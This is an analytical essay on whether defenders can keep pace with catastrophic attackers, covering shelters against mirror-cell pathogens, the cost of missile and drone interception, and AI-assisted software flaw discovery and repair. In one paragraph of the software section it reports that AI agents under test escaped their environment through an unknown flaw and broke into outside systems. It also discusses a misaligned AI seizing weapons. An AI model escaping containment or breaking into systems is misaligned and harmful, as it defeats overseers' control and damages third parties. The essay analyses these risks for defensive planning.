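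Whether a thousandfold reduction is enough depends on how many cells it takes to start an infection, which nobody knows. If an unprotected person would inhale a thousand living cells a day and a single one could kill, a thousandfold reduction would still let in about one a day. *The Four Pillars* accepts that a factor of 100 may not protect people who work outdoors in this scenario. It suggests stockpiling better masks, some of which have protection factors above 1,000, or adding powered units that blow filtered air into the mask. People would also have to grow food in sealed greenhouses if their crops were dying. Barriers might keep many people alive for months, but to survive longer they would need medicines that work against mirror cells.

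### Shelters

Patel and colleagues sketch two kinds of safe zone for this situation, a highly engineered structure and a simpler design that people could fit into an existing house. In both, fans push filtered air inside so that any leak blows outwards. The research is at an early stage, and their main recommendation is to build prototypes and answer basic questions about how well they work. *The Four Pillars* suggests that ordinary people might be able to improvise a clean room within two weeks, for example by making air filters from household insulation and pushing air through them with the furnace fan. It describes this idea as speculative and proposes spending $5 million to $10 million a year on testing it.

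Finland and Switzerland already have bomb shelters for their populations that protect against biological and chemical attack. *The Four Pillars* estimates that these shelters could hold about 0.2 per cent of humanity, or some 16 million people, for as long as the food lasted. Bunkers built to survive a global catastrophe are far more expensive. One estimate for a single bunker, including about 20 years of operation, is $200 million to $20 billion, and an earlier guess was $100 million to $300 million. If a bunker held 100 people, the first estimate would work out at $2 million to $200 million per person. At $2 million each, protecting everyone would cost well over 100 times the world's yearly output.

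Bunkers therefore meet only the loosest standard of success, which is avoiding extinction. The Finnish and Swiss shelters could do better for their own countries if people reached them in time. Neither bunkers nor these shelters would prevent extortion, because an attacker could still threaten everyone outside.

A shelter that people enter only after the alarm may admit someone who is already infected. If one person in a thousand is infected, the chance that at least one carrier is among the first 100 to enter is about 10 per cent. For a shelter of 1,000 people it is 63 per cent. Once a carrier was inside, the filters would keep the germ in. Small, separate shelters would limit the damage, as would a test at the door if it could recognise the germ. A permanent crew would avoid the problem, but its members would have to live in isolation for years before any attack.

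## Evidence from missile defence and drone warfare

The damage from missiles and drones is roughly proportional to how many get through, so partial protection is worth more against them than against a contagious germ. The wars of 2025 and 2026 have produced a lot of evidence about what that protection costs.

### Expensive interceptors and cheap ones

The cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of sending it, has to allow for misses. If an interceptor costs K and hits with probability P, and defenders fire one at a time until they hit, they use 1/P interceptors per weapon on average. When the attacking weapon costs A, the ratio is

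K / (P × A)

C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) puts the Patriot interceptor, the main Western defence against ballistic missiles, at over $3 million. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds, costs as little as $35,000. Ukraine spends about 85 times as much as Russia when it fires a Patriot at a Shahed.

Ukrainian firms have since developed small interceptor drones that chase a Shahed and ram it. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and President Zelenskyy puts their average success rate at 68 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said they brought down more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds destroyed over Kyiv in February 2026. A defence ministry adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down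 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) said that one model had downed more than 3,000 by late April. At a 68 per cent success rate, that would have taken about 4,400 interceptors, costing $13 million, to destroy drones that cost Russia over $100 million.

The table applies the formula to several pairings. The ballistic missile rows assume that defenders fire 2.5 Patriots at each missile. The $500 quadcopter price is the illustrative figure from the earlier swarm example.

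| Defence | Cost of stopping one weapon | Attacking weapon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot at $3 million | $3 million | Shahed, $35,000 | 86 |
| Interceptor drone at $4,000, hitting 68 per cent of the time | $5,900 | Shahed, $35,000 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 Patriots at $3.9 million | $9.8 million | Ballistic missile, $1 million | 10 |
| 2.5 Patriots at $3.9 million | $9.8 million | Ballistic missile, $3 million | 3 |
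| Interceptor drone, as above | $5,900 | Quadcopter, $500 | 12 |

Cheap interceptors have thus cut the cost ratio against Shaheds about 500-fold. The real improvement is smaller, because the figures leave out radars and crews. The success rates also come from Ukrainian officials, whose country hopes to export the interceptors. But some estimates put a Shahed's price above $100,000, which would make the ratio even better for the defender.

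DroneXL's *Ukraine Is Scaling Up Interceptor Drones* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that Russia is already adapting by testing jet-powered drones that fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, while one of the main Ukrainian interceptors reaches about 350.

Defenders have other cheap options. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) describes Ukrainian crews shooting down Shaheds with machine guns mounted on trucks and aircraft. Bullets cost almost nothing by comparison, but each gun protects only a small area. Jamming uses no ammunition, and *Drone Saturation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says Ukraine has come to rely on it to make drones miss when there are too many to shoot down. Jamming does not work on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to their operator. The British government puts the cost of a shot from its DragonFire laser at about £10, but a laser needs fairly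 clear air and has to stay on one target at a time.

None of these does much against a ballistic missile, which arrives at several times the speed of sound. The newest Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million (Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to an unnamed observer in JNS's *Israel, US seek to replenish missile interceptors after Iran war*, an American THAAD interceptor, which works at higher altitudes, costs about $14 million and an Israeli Arrow 3 about $2.5 million. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) estimates that Iran's ballistic missiles cost from the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million each.

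Tom Karako of CSIS says in Breaking Defense's *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’* (2026) that operational success is what matters, not the cost per round. An Iranian strike on the American naval headquarters in Bahrain did about $200 million of damage, so $10 million of interceptors would have been cheap by comparison. But a defender can run out of interceptors even if each one is worth its price. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that American forces used more than 1,000 Patriots in the Iran war, against 172 delivered in the whole 2026 fiscal year, and that stocks will not recover until 2029.

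A ratio of 10 would also be a heavy burden for a world that had to protect everyone. By the earlier formula, if an attacker spent 0.1% of world output on ballistic missiles, the defenders would have to spend 1%.

### Interception rates in two wars

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest recent test of missile defence. By Cicurel's count, Iran had attacked more than a dozen countries by late March, using about 3,770 drones, 1,560 ballistic missiles and a few cruise missiles, and the defenders stopped over 90 per cent of them. More than 180 drones and more than 90 ballistic missiles hit something.

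Cicurel takes this to mean that drones were much harder to stop. But Iran launched more than twice as many drones as ballistic missiles, so by these figures about 5 per cent of the drones hit, against 6 per cent of the missiles. The clearer advantage of drones was their price. At $60,000 per drone, each drone hit cost Iran about $1.3 million. If a ballistic missile costs $1 million, each missile hit cost about $17 million, though a missile does more damage.

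Most interception rates come from the defenders themselves. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' defence ministry said it intercepted 195 of 209 drones and 132 of 137 ballistic missiles on the first day, with the other five missiles falling in the sea. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the Gulf states' rates, which may include missiles shot down by American forces. The rates are plausible, because Ukraine has achieved similar ones when it had enough interceptors.

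Ukraine often has too few interceptors. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* finds that Ukraine often stops more than 85 per cent of long-range attack drones but had stopped only 10.2 per cent of the 167 ballistic missiles Russia had fired so far in 2026. Even a high interception rate allows a lot of damage if the attacks continue. Russia launched nearly 19,000 attack drones during the winter of 2025–26, according to Zelenskyy. If one in ten reached its target, an average of about 21 hit every day.

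Interception rates can also fall quickly within one war. In the first two weeks, only 3 per cent of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel hit populated areas. Between 13 and 22 March that share rose to about 27 per cent, mostly because Iran used more warheads that scatter small bombs over several miles. Israeli officials reportedly admitted letting some of these bombs fall to save interceptors for bigger warheads.

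Iran also attacked the radars that direct the interceptors. It damaged radars or communications at seven American sites, including an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion. Losing one such radar is a common-cause failure because it weakens many interceptor batteries at once.

The defenders could also hit back, which people might not be able to do against a superintelligence. Iran fired over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day but fewer than 30 a day in the second week, after strikes had destroyed many of its launchers. An attacker with hidden factories would be harder to suppress.

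### How many shots it takes to stop everything

Suppose that an attacker sends 100 weapons, that each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, and that one shot's result has no bearing on the next. If defenders fire k interceptors at each weapon, leakage is 0.1^k, and the formula for repeated attacks gives the chance that nothing gets through as

(1 − 0.1^k)^100

| Interceptors per weapon | Expected hits | Chance that none gets through |
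|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 3 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99 per cent |

A defence that lets through one weapon in a hundred will probably be hit at least once in an attack by 100 weapons. If each interceptor independently has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target, defenders need about 400 interceptors, or four per weapon, for a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 100. Against 1,000 weapons they need five per weapon, or 5,000.

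Defenders can save most of the extra interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. This method, called "shoot-look-shoot", would take about 1.1 interceptors per incoming weapon on average. It takes time, and Iranian missiles reach the Gulf states in three to ten minutes, so crews there usually fire more than one interceptor at once. In June 2025, defenders of the Al Udeid air base in Qatar reportedly fired 30 Patriots to stop 13 of 14 missiles, according to Forecast International's *Israel-Iran Air War* (2025).

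The same arithmetic reduces the advantage of interceptor drones. If each has a 68 per cent chance of stopping a Shahed, defenders would need about eight per Shahed for a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 100 in an attack. If they had no time to check whether one interceptor had hit before launching the next, they would spend $32,000 on each Shahed, nearly as much as it cost Russia. The favourable cost ratio of 0.17 therefore assumes that defenders either have time to check or can accept some Shaheds getting through.

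These figures assume independent misses, and the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) warns that extra interceptors do not make up for a design flaw they all share. Similarly, if a radar fails to detect three low-flying drones out of 100, those three get through no matter how many interceptors are available. This probably happened in the Gulf, where radars built to watch high altitudes could not reliably detect Shahed drones, and Iran hit several of the radars.

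### Cities and missile silos

A defence good enough for missile silos can be disastrously inadequate for cities. Silos are defended so that enough missiles survive to retaliate. If an enemy aims one warhead at each of 100 silos and the defence stops half, 50 missiles survive, and the threat of retaliation may be enough to deter the attack. If the same defence were used around 100 cities facing the same attack, 50 cities would be destroyed.

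Silos are also tougher than cities. A warhead has to land close to destroy one, so defenders can wait until the last seconds of its flight to intercept it. They can also defend only a few silos and keep secret which ones. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos and the defender has only 40 interceptors. If the defender assigns four to each of ten silos, and each interceptor hits 90 per cent of the time, those ten will almost certainly survive. The attacker does not know which ten are defended, so to be sure of destroying them it has to send more warheads at all 100. A government could not defend cities this way, because it would have to choose ten to save and abandon the rest.

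In conventional attacks on Israel, the harm done by missiles that got through has depended on what they hit. In April 2024, according to the American Physical Society, about ten Iranian warheads hit their targets, two air bases and a radar site, and did little damage. In March 2026, a single missile killed nine people in a residential part of Beit Shemesh.

An AI system with copies at 100 hardened sites is in the same position as the owner of missile silos, while whoever protects people has to defend cities.

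### Defending a country against nuclear missiles

The American Golden Dome programme is the most ambitious current attempt to protect a whole country. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence against missile attacks from any enemy, including Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system that broadly met the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

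More than 60 per cent of the CBO's total pays for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space* explains that these could engage only ten missiles at once. An interceptor has to hit a missile in its first three to five minutes, while its engine is still burning, and at any moment nearly all the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth. Each falls out of orbit after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take about 30,000. To engage an eleventh missile launched at the same moment, the United States would need about 780 more interceptors, costing some $74 billion. Even if the missile cost $100 million, the added interceptors would cost about 740 times as much.

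Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, model how many satellites such a defence needs. An interceptor that flies at speed v and has t seconds to reach its target can cover a circle of radius v × t. The satellites spread over the band of the Earth between latitude L north and latitude L south, where L is the northernmost launch site. For M missiles launched together from one small area, the number of satellites needed is roughly

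4 × R² × sin(L) × M / (v × t)²

where R is the Earth's radius. Take four North Korean missiles with engines that burn for 100 seconds, and interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second and start 30 seconds after launch. Each interceptor can reach 280 kilometres, and the formula gives about 5,600 satellites, in line with the figure of over 5,000 that Stein and colleagues report.

North Korea has no such fast-burning missile yet. Its existing Hwasong-15 missile burns for 289 seconds, and the formula gives only about 410 satellites for defending against four of them. Cutting the burn time to about a third would therefore force the defender to launch nearly 14 times as many satellites. Defenders could also shorten their own delay, but Stein and colleagues point out that a 15-second delay leaves practically no time for anyone to decide whether the rocket is a weapon or a peaceful launch.

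If the missile gets past this stage, its warheads coast through space for 20 minutes or more. Without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon too. The atmosphere doesn't strip the decoys away until about the last ten seconds, when a defence can protect only a limited area such as one city. The American Physical Society concludes that the ability to defend the United States against even a North Korean attack is low and will probably stay low for 15 years.

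The number of warheads makes the problem worse. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, two physicists who led that study, estimate in War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that a limited Russian or Chinese strike might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. If each warhead travelled with ten convincing decoys, the defenders would see 660 objects, and firing four shots at each would take 2,640 interceptors. Stein and colleagues put the price of the SM-3 IIA, the American navy's most advanced interceptor of this type, at roughly $30 million, so the interceptors needed to stop a dozen missiles would cost about $79 billion.

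Golden Dome's aims have since narrowed. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would protect against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. Protecting leaders in a few places is closer to defending silos than cities. A second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other technology that is not ready. He had told Congress in April that he did not yet know whether space interceptors could work "at scale" and "affordably", and that the Pentagon would not build them unless they could, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). By early December the Pentagon had dropped several companies from parts of the competition to develop space interceptors, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian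 report based on Bloomberg's.

A limited defence could still stop a single missile launched by accident, or make an enemy less sure that a small attack would work. But a defence against nuclear missiles has to be nearly perfect to protect a population, and the American Physical Society notes that it can set off an arms race long before it is that good. Advances in AI might help sensors distinguish decoys from warheads, but they would also help the attacker design better decoys.

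### Drones aimed at people

Small drones are already used to hunt individual people. Soldiers in Ukraine watch through a quadcopter's camera as they steer it into vehicles and people, and United Nations monitors reported that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties there in January 2025 than any other weapon. Cicurel reports that Iran used similar drones in 2026, some of them guided by fibre-optic cable. A person usually chooses the target, although some models can steer themselves over the last stretch to it. There is no public record of a large swarm searching for people and choosing its victims without human help.

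Soldiers protect themselves from drones with nets over roads, shotguns, jammers and cover. Most evidence for these measures comes from accounts of the fighting, which rarely show what would have happened without them. The closest data on civilians concerns Iran's cluster warheads, each of which scatters 24 to 80 small bombs. By late March 2026, missile fire had killed 24 civilians in Israel. The small bombs killed nine of them, none of whom was in a shelter. These bombs cannot penetrate a hardened shelter, and a small drone with a similar charge probably could not either. But a drone could wait near the door, whereas a bomb falls at random and the danger is then over.

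Shelter therefore works well against a short attack but poorly against a siege, when people would also need protected routes to food and work. Israel had also spent years building shelters, setting up a national warning system and rehearsing what people should do, which most countries have not done.

Cheap interceptor drones have made stopping a Shahed less expensive than building one, but they do not help much against quadcopters. An interceptor costs $4,000, compared with $35,000 for a Shahed and $500 for a quadcopter. Defenders would need interceptors nearly as cheap as the quadcopters, or guns and lasers that can fire many times for little money. These defences would have to be close to wherever people are.

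Distance gives some protection, because a quadcopter's battery limits it to a few tens of kilometres at most. An attacker can get around this limit by first bringing the drones close to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them near air bases deep inside Russia.

Larger swarms are still a projection. A million drones at $500 each would cost $500 million, and if one in ten killed a person, 100,000 people would die. But nobody has shown that drones could find and identify victims that reliably in a city, or that an attacker could move a million of them into place unnoticed. Mosquito-sized killer drones are even more speculative, since they could carry very little battery or poison. A superintelligence might solve these problems, but it might also build better defences. The saturation argument about defending drones depends on details that are untested in war,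 such as how many attackers fit into one neighbourhood.

### Whether the balance has ever changed

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes much, even when technology does. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. Anyone with a phone now has more computing power than the largest companies did then, yet hackers have not taken over the world. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy, but Tabarrok thinks this is roughly what one would expect as more of the economy moved online.

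He makes the same argument about war and biology. The death rate from war varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

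Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. If a technology makes attacking easier, both sides gain and lose from it, so the balance of power may hardly move. He expects AI to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, without giving small groups the power to destroy countries.

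The war data are weaker support than they appear. The death rate has swung between about 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year, which in a population of 8.2 billion would mean between 82,000 and 8.2 million deaths a year. A return to the average after a catastrophe would not undo the deaths, and a large enough swing could kill everyone. The record also could not include a war that ended civilisation, because only a surviving civilisation could compile it.

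Deaths are also a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence, because they depend on how many people governments will sacrifice before giving up. In the First World War defenders had a strong advantage, yet the death rate was among the highest on the chart. And about eight years of cheap genome sequencing is too short a time to show that nobody will misuse it.

Critics also point to encryption, where the balance did change. Two centuries before the Second World War, a government could hire one expert and have a decent chance of reading an enemy's coded letters. During the war, breaking Germany's Enigma cipher took teams of exceptional mathematicians. After the 1970s, ordinary people gained access to encryption whose mathematics even governments could not be expected to break, and online shopping and banking were built on it. Tabarrok's kind of evidence would miss this large shift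 towards defence. If codes had stayed weak, people would have put much less of value online, and the losses might have looked about as small relative to the internet's size.

The example weakens the claim that the balance between offence and defence is stable, but it gives defenders some hope. It also suggests that a single idea can cause large changes, and an AI system might find such an idea at any time, for either side.

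The more serious objection is that Tabarrok's explanation may not hold for AI attackers. Human victors wanted land that people could live on, workers to tax and a home safe from revenge. An AI attacker with no human population has none to defend, and once it could maintain its own machines, it might not mind if the Earth became uninhabitable. Some critics think the history of invasive species is a better guide than the history of war, but rats and rainforests, unlike humans, did not know what was happening to them and could not prepare.

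Wars between states are good evidence about prices, speeds and how fast each side adapts. Physics and manufacturing would also constrain an AI system's missiles, although it might produce them far more cheaply. These wars are much weaker evidence about an attacker that wants everybody dead. Russia has bombarded Ukraine to force a settlement, and CSIS describes its campaign as an attempt to break political resolve. Iran spread its fire over more than a dozen countries and aimed much of it at oil and shipping to raise the cost of the war. Interception rates from these wars may overstate how well defences would work against an attacker that concentrated everything on killing people.

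No existing defence could stop a full Russian nuclear attack. People have survived because the governments that own the missiles chose not to fire them. A misaligned AI might not be deterred in the same way, but it would first have to take control of the weapons, which would mean defeating the computers and people that guard them.

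## What software security shows

Most protections for people, not only the controls on missiles, depend on software. It compares genetic sequences in germ detectors, runs fans and lamps in buildings, and turns radar signals into targets for interceptor crews. It also runs power stations and automated laboratories. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by hackers using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

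Protections that look separate often share code. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free code library for encrypting messages and checking who sent them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in wolfSSL that would let an attacker forge the certificates machines use to prove their identity. Programmers have since fixed it. If sensors and air systems in many cities had relied on the flawed version, an attacker might have caused a common-cause failure by sending false commands to all of them.

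Each city could use a separately written program instead, but programs written by AI tend to share mistakes. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's record on software flaws, cites a test in which three AI-written versions gave only 43 per cent of the benefit of three independent ones.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a contest in which AI systems searched 54 million lines of code in widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 77 per cent of the flaws and repaired 61 per cent. Nobody knows how many flaws an AI has missed in ordinary software, so later results mostly measure how many of its reports were right.

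By that measure, the best systems matched human experts in 2026. Security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious in open-source programs. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, though only 62.4 per cent as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found two versions before. The main public register of software flaws gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few entries record which tool found the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

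Attackers can use the same skills. A published repair shows where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview turned published repairs into working attacks on browsers within hours. Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners, but GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months later. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. Restricting the best models therefore seems to give defenders a head start of months.

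AI systems have also attacked targets that no person chose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There is no comparable public case in biology.

### Repairing flaws and installing the repairs

AI can now also write good fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its partners had withdrawn only 0.53 per cent of the fixes one of its systems wrote. This is the developer's own figure, and a fix that nobody withdraws can still be incomplete. An older study of 4,080 security fixes found that about 7 per cent did not fully remove the flaw.

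Someone also has to check and accept each repair. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain open-source programs, many of them volunteers, and they had fixed 629. They fixed 25 per cent of the flaws that a security firm had checked first and 5 per cent of those that Anthropic sent directly. Some asked the company to slow down. Of the 87 flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep project, which sends far fewer reports, 82 had been fixed.

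*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this as a queue. If λ reports arrive each month and people can repair at most μ, the backlog grows by

λ − μ

each month whenever λ is the larger. Averaged over a year, Anthropic's figures come to about 420 reports and 50 repairs a month. If the reports stopped, clearing the remaining 4,458 at that pace would take about seven years. Many of the reports are recent and some are probably wrong, so the real wait may be shorter, but faster discovery alone would only lengthen the queue.

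Companies that own their code do better. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had none, they more than doubled the number of flaws they published and still repaired them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, but mainly because the total grew. The number exploited did not change, which is still encouraging because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it.

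Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the repairs, which is often the slowest step. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, against 41 days for manual updates. If machines update at a steady rate, 97 per cent are still exposed a day after the release, when an AI may already have used the repair to build an attack. In large organisations, a repair can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines. The telecoms company Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

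Murphy and Stone call organisations that lag behind on security "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent required a second proof of identity at login. Many run old software that is expensive to change, and companies tend to raise their security spending sharply only after a break-in. Their neglect also harms others if they run water plants or hospitals.

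So far the public records do not show attackers moving faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to a known attack has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues say that defenders may be coping with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale. The second explanation would be worrying, because it would mean that defenders have not yet faced large-scale AI attacks. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that in early December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months, though he did not say how many involved AI.

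### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so even a perfectly written program has them if it uses the affected methods.

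The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of America's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to "post-quantum" algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these newer standards and are no immediate threat to the public.

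Withholding the details gives defenders time but leaves outsiders unable to judge the danger. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of a common cipher, neither of which put any working system at risk. The December findings have some outside confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

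The NSA also reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies answered that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

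Replacing the old methods will take much longer than finding the weaknesses did. Governments set their deadlines before the December announcement, with quantum computers in mind. The table draws on ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) and ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

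| Systems | Target for the new methods |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own | First half of 2027 |
| New commercial equipment for US national security | From 2027 |
| Old US national security systems that cannot run the new methods | Retired by 2030 |
| Most valuable US federal systems | 2030 or 2031, depending on use |
| Highest-priority British systems | 2031 |
| All British systems | 2035 |

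Whitehouse compared the work to fixing the Y2K bug, which required engineers to update systems worldwide before the year 2000. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has the new protection, but the internal networks of some large organisations will need a lot of work. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that owners of some equipment may be unable to update the built-in checks a device uses to recognise genuine software, and may have to buy new hardware. The new methods also will not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded and can decode later.

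The replacements could also have weaknesses. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the new standards, though the attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any realistic one. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM recommends that organisations consider combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not defeat both.

### Buterin's case that defenders win in the end

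In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin predicts that software security will eventually favour defenders strongly. He accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent flaw-finder could do a lot of damage at first. But once such tools are widely available, developers would use them to find flaws in every program before release. They could also use formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

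He supports this with a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of carefully written code, though the trend comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. Google has stronger evidence. It has been writing new code for its Android phone system in programming languages that rule out a whole family of common errors, and that family's share of Android's flaws fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025.

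Buterin also argues that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write code free of such flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines helpless defenders facing an all-powerful attacker, but it assumes that some of those copies work for the defenders. Formal verification makes that assumption less important, because a small program that people understand can check a proof written by an AI they do not trust.

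Software that provably meets its specification can still fail to protect people if the specification leaves something out. For example, a shelter's software might provably keep the air vents shut whenever a sensor detects a germ. If the specification doesn't cover fires, the vents stay shut while the rooms fill with smoke, and an attacker who can fool the sensor can cause this deliberately. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics, where experts often have to check that a computer-verified theorem states what people think it states. Buterin agrees that complicated human intentions will keep causing flaws, but denies that this applies to the question "can an attacker gain root access to the thing keeping us alive?", where root access means full control. He is probably right about that, but people can also die without anyone gaining root access,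 when the system does exactly what its specification requires.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the program. Verified systems have failed mostly where they connect to unverified ones. The December weaknesses are another example, because a proof that a program correctly carries out an encryption method does not show that the method is hard to break.

Scale is a more temporary problem. In October 2026 Anthropic reported proofs that 239 entry points in 123 code libraries would not crash, but only for inputs up to a limited size. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, present or emerging AI tools are more likely to succeed at verifying programs of fewer than 200,000 lines. The code in DARPA's contest was 270 times that length. But the part of a system that has to be trusted can be much smaller than the whole, and engineers can isolate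 it from the rest. The controller of an air filter, for example, needs very little code.

Hardware is harder to secure than software, because a correct program on a sabotaged chip can still do what the attacker wants. Buterin wants factories to build critical chips so that they can be checked, and he expects AI to make this easier. But the chips already inside power stations and weapons were not made that way.

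Old software is the largest gap between the end state Buterin forecasts and the present. In software whose code researchers could date, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in 2026 as in 2025. Garfinkel and Dafoe's saturation argument depends on the number of flaws being limited, and Lbath and colleagues see no sign yet that they are running out. Buterin's forecast is plausible for new, small and well-funded systems. Defenders of other systems have to survive attacks until somebody replaces those systems.

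### What carries over to germs and weapons

The most useful lesson for biology is that a software fix takes much longer to distribute than to develop, as a vaccine does. Giving defenders early access also seems worth copying, but a head start of four to eight months, though long enough to update a browser, is too short to put lamps and filters in most of the world's buildings.

Buterin's main argument applies less well to protecting people. Developers control their code, so they can find and fix flaws before release. Nobody can release a corrected human body, as Smith's contrast between bodies and code implies. Protection for people also costs more to distribute than a software update, since each person needs a separate dose or mask.

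Physical defence is somewhere in between. Engineers can update the software in a radar or an interceptor in weeks, but building more interceptors takes years. As with laboratories, secure software can keep an attacker from hijacking weapons but not from building its own.
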